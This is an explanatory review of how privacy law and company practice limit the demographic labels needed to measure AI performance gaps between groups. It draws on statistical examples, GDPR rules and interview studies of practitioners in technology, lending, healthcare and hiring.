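# Privacy Requirements and the Need for Demographic Data in Disaggregated Evaluation of AI Systems

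## Why measuring subgroup performance requires demographic labels

A disaggregated evaluation measures how well an AI system works for different groups of people and reports each group's result separately. The groups may be defined by race, sex, age, disability or a combination of these. Evaluators use the method to find performance gaps, which are differences between groups in a measure such as the error rate. To sort the results by group, they need demographic labels that record which group each person in the test belongs to. Privacy requirements in data protection law, contracts and companies' own rules often make this difficult by limiting who may collect such labels, for what purpose and for how long. Companies, public agencies and legislators have tried several ways to measure performance gaps while following these rules.

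Disaggregated evaluation began outside AI. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age. Among the AI cases it describes, one study found that five commercial speech-recognition systems made far more word errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. Another study, Gender Shades, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates were higher for women with darker skin than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall. Follow-up work found that the study had prompted the companies to address the gaps.

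### What an average hides

Suppose a system has 10,000 users. Group A has 9,000 of them, and 5% encounter an error. Group B has the other 1,000, and 15% encounter an error. With 450 errors in group A and 150 in group B, the overall error rate is 6%. Group B's error rate is three times group A's, but the overall rate is only one percentage point higher than group A's. Barocas and colleagues give a more extreme example with 100 test records, 90 from one group and 10 from another. A system that gets every record right in the first group and every record wrong in the second is still 90% accurate overall.

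*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong et al., 2024) describes the standard way to find performance gaps between groups, which is to split the test data by group and compute the chosen metric within each one. For example, a group's error rate is the number of errors in that group divided by the number of people in it. The calculation is simple, but splitting the data is hard because a record without a demographic label can't be assigned to a group.

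Suppose the company asks its users which group they belong to and 5% answer, in the same proportions as the whole user base. It then has labels for 500 people, about 50 of them in group B, and can expect seven or eight errors among those 50. The standard error of an error rate p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 5 percentage points here. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 10 points, so group B's true error rate could plausibly be as low as 5% or as high as 25%. With labels for all 1,000 members of the group, the margin would be 2.2 points.

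The gap between the groups is just as uncertain. Its simple 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 20.1 points, so the threefold gap narrowly misses significance. Another standard test calculates how likely a gap at least this large would be if both groups shared one error rate. It gives a p-value of about 0.005, which is clearly significant. The two methods disagree because the interval uses group B's own 15% error rate, which implies more variance than the pooled 6% rate used in the test. An evaluator with these results has decent grounds for thinking that a gap exists but very little idea of its size.

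All of this assumes that the people who answer resemble the people who don't. If the system works best for the members of group B who answer, the estimate will be too low, and collecting more answers from the same kind of people will make it more precise without correcting the bias.

Combining attributes shrinks the groups quickly. In Herlihy and colleagues' test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and six were female, over 80 and Hispanic. Combining gender, age and race or ethnicity gave 32 groups, of which eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. Some metrics use only part of a group, which reduces the sample further. The false negative rate here is the share of patients readmitted to hospital within 30 days whom the system failed to flag, so it is undefined for the six women if none of them was readmitted in that time.

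Evaluators usually drop small groups or merge them into a category like "other". *meval* (2025) presents a statistical toolbox for subgroup analysis that lets the user set a minimum group size and attaches a confidence interval to every result. Herlihy and colleagues instead fit a regression that uses information from related groups, such as other patients in the same age band, and their estimates for small groups were considerably more accurate than the standard ones. Their method still requires a demographic label for each record.

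### Design choices, and the people whose data is used

Two evaluators with the same labels can still reach different results because they design their evaluations differently. Barocas and colleagues describe the choices involved, starting with the goal. An evaluator may want to show that a gap exists or to find its cause, and may study particular people who have already encountered the system or people who might encounter it later. A confirmatory evaluation tests a stated hypothesis and has to account for everything else that affects performance. An exploratory evaluation is looser and cannot give a conclusive answer. Barocas and colleagues classify most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

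Outside evaluators may be more credible, but they usually see only a system's outputs, while the development team knows the components and can test before release. Testing one component alone can mislead. For example, a face-identification test that uses only photographs in which software has already detected a face leaves out everyone the detector missed. A laboratory test also leaves out the poor lighting and human operators of a real workplace. Evaluators can hold such conditions constant, which may hide performance gaps between groups that appear only in bad light, or vary them and record each one, which takes more data.

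Which harm an evaluation detects depends on the metric. At an office door with face recognition, a false negative shuts out an employee, while a false positive lets in a stranger. A disparity can also look larger or smaller depending on how it is presented. False negative rates of 1% for women and 10% for non-binary people differ by nine percentage points, or by a factor of ten.

Race and gender are social categories, and official documents may contradict how people describe themselves, so self-reported labels are especially valuable. Guessing someone's race or gender from their appearance leads to mistakes and imposes an identity on them without their say. Evaluators can group people by a visible trait, such as skin tone, but can then conclude little about race. Barocas and colleagues add that some people may not want the evaluation, whatever its benefits, because a dataset that records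 group membership can itself do harm.

The source of the test data largely determines how these people fare. Barocas and colleagues compare four:

| Source of test data | Group labels | Consent and payment | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | Often missing, so evaluators may have to infer them | Difficult, since there is rarely a way to contact people | Less than a new collection |
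| Data scraped from the web | Evaluators often have to add them | Difficult; a photographer's licence is not the sitter's consent | More time than reuse; cost varies |
| Data from the system's own use | May be missing | Contact is sometimes possible | Varies |
| Data collected directly from people | People can supply their own | Easiest to arrange | By far the most |

Gender Shades shows the trade-offs in practice. The paper examined two existing face datasets and found that darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of one and 4.4% of the other, too few for its purpose. It built a new dataset from official photographs of parliamentarians in six countries and restricted it to non-commercial research to prevent misuse, so companies could not use it to check their own products.

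Direct collection gives the best labels and the clearest consent, but it places the greatest burden on the groups that the evaluation is meant to help. A large share of a small, disadvantaged group has to take part. The collection tools may also exclude some members. Barocas and colleagues cite work in which many people with disabilities could not record and upload the video or speech samples that might have improved a system for them.

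Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that equal performance across groups does not establish fairness. They analysed the best predictor the data would allow under several kinds of difference between groups, and it was not guaranteed to have equal average performance under any of them. Suppose an illness is easier to predict in old people than in middle-aged people, and one group is older than the other. A model that predicts as well as possible for everyone will score better on the older group. If the two groups score the same, the model may be predicting worse than it could for one of them.

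Pfohl and colleagues also warn about selection bias. When the test data do not represent the people on whom the system will be used, a comparison may be invalid unless the evaluator can justify an assumption about how people came to be in the data. Relying on users who volunteer their ethnicity can introduce this bias. The researchers suggest supplementing the plain comparison with a weighted one, which compares each group with the whole population, adjusted to match the group on a chosen factor such as health history. If the difference disappears, that factor may explain it, although the evaluator can't always distinguish this from a badly fitted model. The weighted comparison also requires more personal data than the plain one, because each person's label must be linked to their other details.

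### The privacy side

Most of the vocabulary comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4, which Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD) reprints in *CHAPTER I*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A demographic label attached to a customer record meets this definition. White reports in an October 2026 news article, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that EU governments want to keep the definition in the current amendments to the bloc's digital laws.

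The working rules are in Articles 5 to 9, in the CNPD's *CHAPTER II*. Purpose limitation means that an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. If a company asks for customers' dates of birth to check that they are adults, and then uses them to sort error rates by age, it has a second purpose. It must then show that the two purposes are compatible, find another legal ground, or rely on the regulation's more lenient treatment of statistics and research. Data minimisation limits an organisation to the data it needs for its purpose. A translation app can run without knowing anybody's ethnicity, so providing the service doesn't justify holding that information. To collect it for an evaluation, the company would have to name the evaluation as the purpose and collect no more than the evaluation needs.

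Article 9 goes further for special category data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. It prohibits processing these data unless an exception applies, and the EU has written specific rules for bias testing. A disability label will usually count as health data. Sex and age are not special categories, so an evaluator in the EU faces fewer legal restrictions when comparing men with women than when comparing ethnic groups.

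Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but its conditions make large samples hard to collect. People must give consent freely and for a specific purpose, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. When regulators and courts judge whether consent was free, they must pay close attention to whether the company made its service conditional on data that the service did not need. In practice, a company that relies on consent therefore has to make the ethnicity question optional, and many users will skip it, which is how an evaluator ends up with labels for only 50 people out of 1,000.

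### Why removing names is not enough

Removing names from records may only pseudonymise them. The GDPR uses this term when someone could still connect the records to people by using additional information kept separately, such as a table that matches customer numbers to names. Pseudonymous data remain personal data for whoever can make that connection. Anonymous data fall outside the regulation, but the standard for anonymity is much higher.

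*How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, from the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, illustrates the difficulty of anonymising data with a table of six hospital patients from the first week of COVID-19 admissions in part of South London. The table gives only age band, hospital area and condition. One patient is in their twenties, which was rare at that stage, so someone with a news report might be able to identify them. The ICO also describes how Netflix published film ratings from 500,000 subscribers in 2006, considering them anonymous. Researchers matched the ratings with reviews on a public film website and identified the records of known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences.

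The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) illustrate how common traits can identify someone in combination. In a street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, only one person is doing both, so the combination identifies that person. Demographic labels can identify people in the same way, and each label an evaluator adds makes a unique combination more likely.

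Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. If a hospital sends patient records without names to an independent research institute that has no realistic way of identifying anyone, the records may be anonymous data for the institute. But if an agency analyses records on behalf of a retailer that can identify its customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. Hiring an outside evaluator therefore does not by itself exempt the labels from the law. Promising to anonymise them immediately does not exempt them either, because the EDPB treats anonymisation as a use of personal data, which must have a legal basis and, for special category data, an exception under Article 9. The EDPB presumes that the legal basis and exception for the earlier processing also cover anonymisation when it belongs to the same activity and serves the same purposes.

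Small groups are the easiest to re-identify, and publishing only totals does not always protect them. If a hospital reported that the system had selected none of the six Hispanic women over 80 for extra care, anyone who knew that a neighbour was one of the six would know that the system had not selected her. Totals can also expose someone through subtraction. In an EDPB example, a company publishes the combined pay of its six engineers, €550,000, while an internal report gives the combined pay of a team with five of them, €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. One exposed person can be enough to bring a whole dataset back under the GDPR, unless the holder treats the risky part separately. The EDPB adds that most known re-identification techniques run on ordinary computers and that AI agents will probably make them even cheaper.

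A minimum group size reduces this risk, and it also removes from the report the people about whom the average says least.

### Which steps need a label for each person

The conflict between evaluation and privacy is narrower than it first looks, because only part of an evaluation handles individual labels. A simple comparison of error rates goes like this:

1. The evaluator chooses the groups and the metric. This needs no individual labels, though census totals help in judging how many people to test. An evaluator who wants equal numbers from each group does need labels this early, to recruit them.
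2. The system produces its outputs, and the evaluator marks each one right or wrong. No labels.
3. The evaluator sorts the marked outputs by group. This needs a label for every person counted, joined to that person's result. Some evaluators use an inferred label here, estimated from other data such as a name.
4. The evaluator counts the people and the errors in each group. Individual records have then done their work.
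5. The evaluator calculates the error rates, the gap and the margins of error. Group totals are enough. In the opening example, four numbers do it: 9,000 people with 450 errors, and 1,000 people with 150.
6. The evaluator publishes the results, again from totals, perhaps with some random noise added to protect small groups.

The evaluator has to return to the third step to answer further questions. Splitting group B by age, adjusting for health history as Pfohl and colleagues recommend, and retesting after a repair all require individual labels. If the company has deleted them, as the GDPR's limit on storage may require, it has to collect them again.

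The totals in the fifth step also have to be errors counted within each group, not headcounts. If group B makes up 10% of users and the system fails 6% of the time overall, group B's error rate could be anything from zero to 60%, so the gap between groups can't be calculated from those figures. Narrowing that range requires a calculation that links people's labels to their own results. The AI company does not have to perform this calculation, and nobody has to keep the linked records afterwards.

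## Ten product teams with no approved way to collect labels

Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, asked product teams to plan disaggregated evaluations of their own systems and recorded where they had difficulty. The participants were 33 practitioners from ten teams at three unnamed technology companies. The teams' products included text prediction software, a chatbot, tools that summarise documents and meetings, a fraud detector and a tool that extracts skills from résumés.

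The researchers first interviewed a manager from each team for 30 to 60 minutes. Seven teams then took part in two 90-minute online workshops, held two to six weeks apart, while the other three declined. The workshops followed the design questions of Barocas and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study. Each team had to decide what good performance meant, which uses and groups to examine, what data it would need and how to judge the result. The researchers encouraged the teams to keep planning between the two sessions, but none of them did.

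Most teams struggled to choose a metric. One text prediction team normally counted how often users accepted a suggestion, though its members thought this was a poor measure of the suggestions' quality. On the fraud detection team, the fraud specialists wanted a strict model, while the business side worried that it would flag almost every client. The team's manager said that its customers, the money-transfer companies that used the detector, decided which metric was best; nobody consulted the people whose payments it might wrongly flag.

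### Why the teams had no labels

A member of the résumé team said that access to data was its hardest fairness problem. The participant did not think the company had "a real approved data collection method" and described "competing interests", because the company protected privacy by not collecting identifiable data, while the team needed data that represented the people using its product. Madaio and colleagues report that privacy rules restricted other teams in the same way, though they don't say how many of the ten. They add that earlier research, including work by Andrus and colleagues in 2021, had found this tension in several fields.

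Agreements with customers were a separate obstacle. Even with approval from the company's own privacy staff, the résumé team and some others would have had to make large changes to their engineering infrastructure or data-sharing policies before they could collect labels.

Inexperience made the shortage of demographic data worse. An applied scientist on a text prediction team said the company had no precedent or framework for collecting it, and many of the other teams had hardly ever done so. Some of the shortage may therefore have come from teams not knowing how to ask for the data, rather than from a rule against asking.

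### The workarounds

The résumé team was trying to develop a "side channel data collection method", presumably a way to obtain labels outside the product's normal flow of data, such as a separate survey of users. To match labels with results, the survey would have to either include an identifier that links back to the product, which brings back the privacy problem, or collect new test material from everyone who answers. Users could easily refuse as long as the product worked the same either way, so the sample would be limited to people willing to tell a software company their race or disability.

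The applied scientist wondered about paying for a focus group or buying a dataset in a similar way. A team could then recruit speakers of a particular dialect instead of waiting for them to turn up. Strangers can also turn the offer down without consequences, although the fee puts more pressure on someone who is short of money. The main weakness is size, because a focus group of ten may show what kind of thing goes wrong but can't measure a performance gap. A much larger paid collection could measure the gap, but it would cost much more.

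Three teams discussed using their own colleagues as a source of demographic data. A member of the meeting-summary team said that until someone resolved the privacy issues, the "only path forward" was to ask a fraction of the company's employees for their demographic data. One of the text prediction teams had begun exploring the same idea.

Employees are a convenient but poor sample. The applied scientist pointed out that the data would come only from "people who type like us, talk like us". The meeting-summary team expected mostly English data, although its product served speakers of other languages. The problem is even clearer for the résumé tool, because everyone in the sample would already have a job at a technology company.

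The sample would also be small. Suppose a company asks 2,000 employees, 20% agree, and 3% of those belong to the group the team is worried about. That makes 12 people. Each might supply hundreds of messages, so the test set would look large, but the team would learn little about the rest of the group from more messages by the same 12 people.

Madaio and colleagues object to the sample, but consent is also a problem. The teams meant participation to be voluntary, but employees may worry that refusing will look uncooperative to an employer who controls their pay and promotions, or that an answer about a disability will reach their manager. An employer may therefore struggle to show that consent was freely given, as the GDPR requires. The text prediction team was also considering linking the labels to employees' own messages, so staff might have read a colleague's messages just after learning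 about that person's health or sexuality. In a recorded meeting, one person's consent doesn't cover everyone else who spoke. An outside firm could collect the labels without telling the employer who took part, which would ease the pressure on employees but wouldn't improve the sample.

The teams' remaining option was to use any data that already existed. A manager on the document-summary team said, "We take anything that we can get." The people included in this data depend on why someone else collected it, and nobody asks them whether they agree to the new use.

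The member of the résumé team wanted the company to have one group run a "data clearinghouse" from which every team could borrow test data. Madaio and colleagues doubted that one collection could suit so many different products and countries. A clearinghouse would also put a lot of sensitive data in one place, and the GDPR's purpose limitation rule would require the company to specify from the start how all those teams might use it.

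### Choosing groups by what data was available

Each team in the workshops named more groups than a single evaluation could cover, and participants argued about which to prioritize more than anything else. Some wanted to start with the worst harms. Others considered the number of users affected, the risk of bad publicity or the importance of a group to customers.

Members of several teams, including the résumé and meeting-summary teams, said they would prioritise groups they already had data on or worked with. The résumé team already had a connection with an accessibility group, so one member gave the highest priority to people who dictate their résumés. This may well have been the right place to start, since the member thought the product might put those people at a disadvantage. But another group with equally bad results and no connection to the team could easily have gone unmentioned.

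Three of the seven teams also favoured gaps they could fix easily. A member of the text prediction team gave the example of British English, which the team had addressed quickly. Madaio and colleagues thought it unlikely that speakers of British English were getting especially poor service. The team's applied scientist thought the likely harm to speakers of African American English was greater.

Privacy rules can influence which problems a company looks for and how precisely it measures them. Ethnicity is harder to record than a language setting, so a team that uses the data it has may compare British with American users and never check whether its software works worse for Black Americans. Its results will then show no racial gap, and a reader won't be able to tell whether the team looked for one.

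The study supports this only indirectly, because the workshops stopped at planning and participants were describing what they would do. An approved way to collect labels would also have removed only one of several obstacles. Data can be expensive, and money was short. One manager had no budget for gathering or labelling extra data. Several teams said their leaders wanted evidence of a performance gap before paying for an evaluation, but only an evaluation could produce that evidence. Teams were also under pressure to launch quickly in new countries.

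### What later interviews add

Because the companies are anonymous, readers can't check which privacy rules applied or how strict they were. Six of the seven workshop teams worked on language products. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about fairness in AI, so their participants probably cared about the subject more than most practitioners do.

The study is also old for this field. Madaio and colleagues dated their manuscript to 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. One of the ten teams made a chatbot, but none made an AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself. Some product teams now build on a general-purpose model that they did not train. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners who do this by writing prompts and fitting the model into a product. They have to assess qualities that depend on how the model is used and are often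 hard to define. Such a team has to decide what counts as an error before it can compare error rates between groups.

The newer interviews suggest that many practitioners do too little fairness evaluation to need labels. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people whose projects spanned 23 countries. Most worked in teams of four to 12. The invitations did not mention fairness, so the sample should be less skewed towards people already interested in it. Twelve participants described little or no evaluation of fairness, 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as overall accuracy, and only three used fairness metrics. These counts are rough because the researchers sorted open-ended answers into themes. When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the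 26 left it out of the decision.

One participant at first considered a model fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The system in Barocas and colleagues' example, which failed everyone in the smaller group, would pass that test. Another participant had removed attributes such as gender and city from a model's inputs and believed this made the model fairer. Checking whether it did would still require demographic labels.

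Participants in this study also raised access to data. A software engineer in finance said that only about 40% of the data from organisations such as banks was visible, and a consultant said restricted access was the main difficulty. An engineer in Ecuador described a system that recognised dark-skinned people poorly because its data came from the United States. The engineer's company had its own team to create and label data, which Madaio and colleagues' participants lacked. Another participant asked a chatbot the same question in versions representing Christians and Muslims and compared the answers, a method that doesn't require labels for real users.

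In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 fairness specialists from companies and universities and found constraints similar to those of the ten teams. Practitioners had to balance competing interests, lacked power or access, and had trouble winning support from others. The researchers conclude that people under these constraints settle for an evaluation that is good enough. A test on office volunteers would be an example.

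*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 11 practitioners who were much happier with the rules. They worked at seven very large technology companies and built recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that each user sees. Legal staff reviewed their requests for data and told them which sensitive attributes to leave out of their systems. The practitioners were overwhelmingly positive about the legal team, and one said that it helped them comply with the company's values. Although the paper was published in 2025, the interviews took place in 2022, only slightly later than those of Madaio and colleagues.

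The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The legal staff in the second study were deciding what could go into a system, while the ten teams needed demographic labels to test one. A company can forbid putting the labels into a system but allow testing with them if it gives them to people who don't build the system.

Many US lenders run disaggregated evaluations. Madaio and colleagues had called for research on organisations that are obliged to do so, and *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) provides it through 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a unit responsible for preventing discrimination. Testing was routine, mainly because regulators inspect lenders whether or not anyone has complained. Since the interviews, the US consumer finance regulator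 has removed liability for unjustified unequal effects from its lending rules, so the pressure to test may now be weaker.

At many of these lenders, only the testing unit could see demographic data. This separation was meant to keep race out of lending decisions, not to protect privacy, but it shows that model builders do not need the labels themselves. It also makes models harder to fix. One engineer said that model builders would learn that they had to change a model without seeing the analysis that might show them how.

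Another lender let its model builders use an automatic tool that estimated bias without showing them anyone's race. The lender limited how many times they could run the tool, because a builder who tried 150 versions of a model could start to infer demographic information from the results.

Firms under legal pressure still chose which groups to test based on the data available. Lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses, which regulators have accepted, but lenders have no comparable method for most other characteristics. An engineer told Black and colleagues that testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law also protects other groups. The engineer said firms had little interest in working out how to test for the rest because regulators were satisfied with the existing tests. An outside specialist said that data on disability was much harder to collect.

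## Who refuses demographic data inside companies, and why

When a product team asks for demographic labels, the answer usually comes from lawyers, privacy and policy staff, or senior managers. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 38 practitioners about how such requests had gone. They came from 26 organisations, with at most five from any one. Ten were engineers, data scientists or other technical staff, nine led larger teams, and seven managed products or projects. The other 12 were researchers, outside consultants, and legal or policy staff, four of each. Most worked for technology companies, and about 80% were in the United States. Their fields included hiring, healthcare, finance, advertising, telecoms and social media.

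The researchers interviewed 38 people in calls of 60 to 75 minutes. They asked participants to describe specific attempts to use demographic data to test for bias, including failed ones, and whose approval they had needed. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, mailing lists, news reports and LinkedIn, so the sample probably leans towards people who wanted the data. Only four participants were legal or policy staff, so most accounts of a refusal come from people who were refused.

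Almost every participant called access to demographic data a significant barrier. Nearly all the companies that collected their own data had gender and age, and they often used them to look for bias. Race seemed important in every field, but few practitioners outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance could see data on it, so most did not test for racial bias. A product manager in social media said people asked "Where's race?" whenever the team did an assessment.

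Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, had already found demand for tools that test fairness without demographic data on individuals. They interviewed 35 practitioners and then surveyed 267. The survey asked 69% of respondents about such tools, and 70% of those, roughly 130 people or just under half the sample, said the tools would be very or extremely useful. Among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected they might have missed some.

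Some of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees had tried to manage without individual demographic labels. One hiring team built a program, the "SETHtimator", that guessed sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it because it was buggy. Others tried using demographic totals for a whole region or organisation. A practitioner in education pointed out that a school's overall make-up reveals little if only its gifted or remedial students use the product.

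### What a request has to get past

Legal and policy staff often begin by asking whether the team needs the data. A participant at a social media company told Andrus and colleagues about long discussions, first with both departments and then with people outside the company, about whether being able to measure a gap justified the loss of privacy. Many participants had seen requests stall over this question. Like the ten teams in the previous section, they could not show a gap without first getting the data.

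Race and ethnicity data meet more resistance than gender or age data because the GDPR treats them as special category data. Few participants thought the regulation made this data impossible to collect, but their companies generally preferred not to risk collecting it on a large scale. Companies that had such data usually got it from a government dataset, from public data in which people had described themselves, or by collecting it under a rule that clearly applied. Some companies also ran small user studies with informed consent, payment and strict legal review.

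Companies could infer race from other data instead of asking for it, but they disliked that too. Under the GDPR and California's privacy law, people can ask a company for the data it holds on them. A legal or policy specialist said it was unclear under some laws whether this included inferred labels. A company that had guessed its users' ethnicity might therefore have to show the guesses to users, many of whom would not have known it was making them. Another participant's company would not infer race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent, so it would still have to ask users first.

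Lawyers also worry about what testing will find. If a company measures a performance gap and doesn't fix it, the result could leak or become evidence in a lawsuit. A product manager described lawyers weighing this risk against the benefits of testing. The fear was greatest when nobody had a plan for fixing a gap, either because no good method existed or because fixing it might conflict with the company's priorities. A participant in finance said that very few customers answered their company's optional demographic survey, but that collecting the data more reliably could increase the company's liability.

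Companies also worry about how the question will look to users. One manager imagined a company already "in trouble with data" asking its customers whether they were Black or white, and said that the subject was "kind of off the table". Publicity can also lead companies to collect demographic data. A consultant had seen companies face public anger over a biased service, after which obeying the law no longer seemed enough, and some of them began limited data collection in response.

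Even a lawful and uncontroversial request for demographic data takes money and time. One consultant doubted that any platform would show a pop-up about gender identity to millions of existing users. Some teams had to show that better data would help meet the company's performance targets, which often had nothing to do with fairness. If the team's other arguments failed, the company could drop the work. A substantial minority of participants had shelved work on groups that mattered to them but not to their organisations. When one researcher reported a gap to a policy team, the team replied that the company had no policy on the subject, "so why are you testing for it?"

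A lawyer who refuses for these reasons gives very little weight to the people the system may be failing. A leak or lawsuit would hurt the company, and perhaps the lawyer who approved the collection. If the company never looks for a gap, the users in the worse-off group are harmed and may not know it. A lawyer can therefore have good professional reasons to refuse an evaluation that would be legal and useful.

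### What the law forbids and what lawyers decline

Some refusals are required by law or policy. Holstein and colleagues note that school policies and a federal student privacy law typically stop companies from collecting individual pupils' demographic data. US law also largely bars lenders from asking about race on applications for ordinary consumer credit, and some health insurers are not allowed to ask about it when people sign up. In the EU, Article 9 of the GDPR can also prevent companies from collecting such data.

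Companies have also refused data they were allowed to collect. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2019) compares how US companies in credit, employment and healthcare obtain demographic data. Many health insurers initially believed that collecting data on race and ethnicity was illegal. Lawyers who examined the question concluded that civil rights law and several state laws permitted it but did not explicitly require it.

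European law had a similar effect on Andrus and colleagues' mostly American participants, whose legal and privacy teams relied on GDPR principles, such as collecting only necessary data, when they handled requests for demographic data. A company must follow these principles for its European users, but extending them to Americans is usually a choice. During the research, the UK's privacy regulator published guidance on using special category data lawfully in fairness tests, and the EU has since written an exception for some bias testing. Andrus and colleagues conclude that stricter privacy law had given cautious lawyers more power even where it did not forbid using the data.

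Much of the law is unclear, and a lawyer who refuses demographic data for that reason may be reading it correctly. For example, the legal status of inferred labels is unclear. US financial companies have also doubted that regulators would spare them from liability if they collected demographic data and found a disparity. According to a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, many privacy laws and bills make exceptions for bias testing, but some do not.

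A legal ban on discrimination doesn't ensure that companies have the data to detect it. A manager in finance told Andrus and colleagues that regulators knew how hard it was to obtain data on sexuality, so they did not enforce that part of the law. The company had a duty not to discriminate against gay customers but no practical way to check whether it was complying.

### Which sectors hold labels

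A request for demographic data can be routine in a hospital but out of the question at a social network. The table combines findings from Andrus and colleagues, Bogen and colleagues, and Holstein and colleagues, mostly for the United States.

| Sector | What evaluators can usually get | Reason | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Often race, ethnicity and language | Treatment, and efforts to reduce unequal outcomes | Many patients don't answer |
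| Employment | Sex and race | Government reporting | Few, old categories |
| Lending | Race for mortgages, mostly estimates for other credit | Different laws for different loans | Model builders rarely see the labels |
| Social media and other platforms | Gender, age and region | Companies consider these less sensitive | Race is usually missing |
| School software | Often only totals for a school | Student privacy rules | The product's users may differ from the school |
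| Suppliers to other businesses | Sometimes no personal data at all | The client holds the data | No direct test on real users |

Healthcare had the fewest internal obstacles, since doctors often need demographic details to treat people and the organisations had already accepted fairer outcomes as a goal. In one case, a model predicted worse results from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff found that part of the cause was a lack of Spanish-language information about sepsis, which they could act on without changing the model. They would have missed this if someone had deleted the language field to make the model fairer.

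Even so, a hospital or insurer may hold demographic data for only some of its patients. Bogen and colleagues report that healthcare organisations have struggled to get most patients to report their race and ethnicity, and that many insurers add estimates based on names and addresses. Experts have advised them to keep these estimates out of patients' medical records and use them only in aggregate. Some insurers also admitted that they hesitated to collect the data because they feared being accused of discrimination.

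Employers collect demographic data because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, has since 1966 required larger private employers to report the number of workers they have by sex, race and type of job each year. Employers must let workers identify themselves, and may judge by appearance or use existing records only if a worker declines. As of 2017, nearly 70,000 employers were filing these reports, which covered more than 50 million people.

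Hiring teams in Andrus and colleagues' study could often use the same categories to test their software. They were also familiar with the agency's "80% rule", under which a tool needs a closer look if it selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of another. If a program shortlists 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The rule made these practitioners more confident than those in other fields, who often did not know how large a gap had to be to matter or how to correct it.

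The federal reports may now end. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose abolishing them. The agency argued that it did not need the data to enforce the law and that the burden outweighed the benefit. It invited comments until August 24 (EEOC, 2026). *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, from the law firm Littler, notes that the portal for the 2026 filings had not opened in May as expected.

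California employers with at least 100 workers must report race, ethnicity and sex by job and pay band whatever the EEOC does, according to another law firm's note, Proskauer's *EEOC Moves to End Demographic Reporting* (2026). Elsewhere, employers would lose a standard reason for needing the data if the federal reports were abolished.

Unlike an employer, a company that sells hiring software may build it without seeing anyone's personal data, because the applicants apply to its clients. Some outside consultants told Andrus and colleagues that they used public datasets resembling the client's to identify likely failures. One drew cause-and-effect diagrams with the client's staff to show how discrimination might enter the system. These methods can help a client decide where to look, but they can't measure disparities between groups of its own users.

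### The case against collecting more

Some researchers think companies are right to hesitate to collect demographic data, though not always for legal reasons. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that more data can leave marginalised people worse off. Their first concern is trust, because people harmed by earlier data collection may reasonably withhold information. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had passed HIV statuses to analytics companies, far fewer shared their status.

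The interviews suggest that this distrust is common and sometimes justified. A social media team asked users whether they would like to give more demographic information, and the consensus was no, because users suspected that the company would use it to decide what to hide from them. A few practitioners were not confident that their own employers would use data collected for fairness tests only for those tests.

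The categories are another weakness. A manager of hiring software complained that the official form had six boxes for race and two for gender. Broad categories can hide the people in most need, as when health researchers group all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders together. Finer categories bring back the problem of tiny groups. Andrus and colleagues point out that five attributes with four options each produce 1,024 combinations.

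Accurate labels can also measure the wrong thing. A person's own description of their race may differ from what others see, and some discrimination depends on what others see. Suppose hosts on a rental site accept 50% of guests they take to be Latino and 80% of all other guests. Of 100 guests who describe themselves as Latino, the hosts recognise 60 as Latino. They accept 30 of those and 32 of the other 40, or 62% overall. An evaluator using self-reported labels would find a gap of 18 points, although the hosts' acceptance rate is 30 points lower for guests they think are Latino. Labels based on appearance would fit this problem better, but someone would have to guess each guest's race.

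Andrus and Villeneuve also worry that data collected for one purpose will be reused for another. In 2019 the US government used prisoners' demographic and criminal records to develop PATTERN, a tool for assessing their risk of reoffending and guiding rehabilitation. The following March, the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it in choosing whom to send home during the COVID-19 pandemic, though it wasn't designed for that. In another case, the US immigration enforcement agency bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Data about some members of a group can also expose members who never shared their own.

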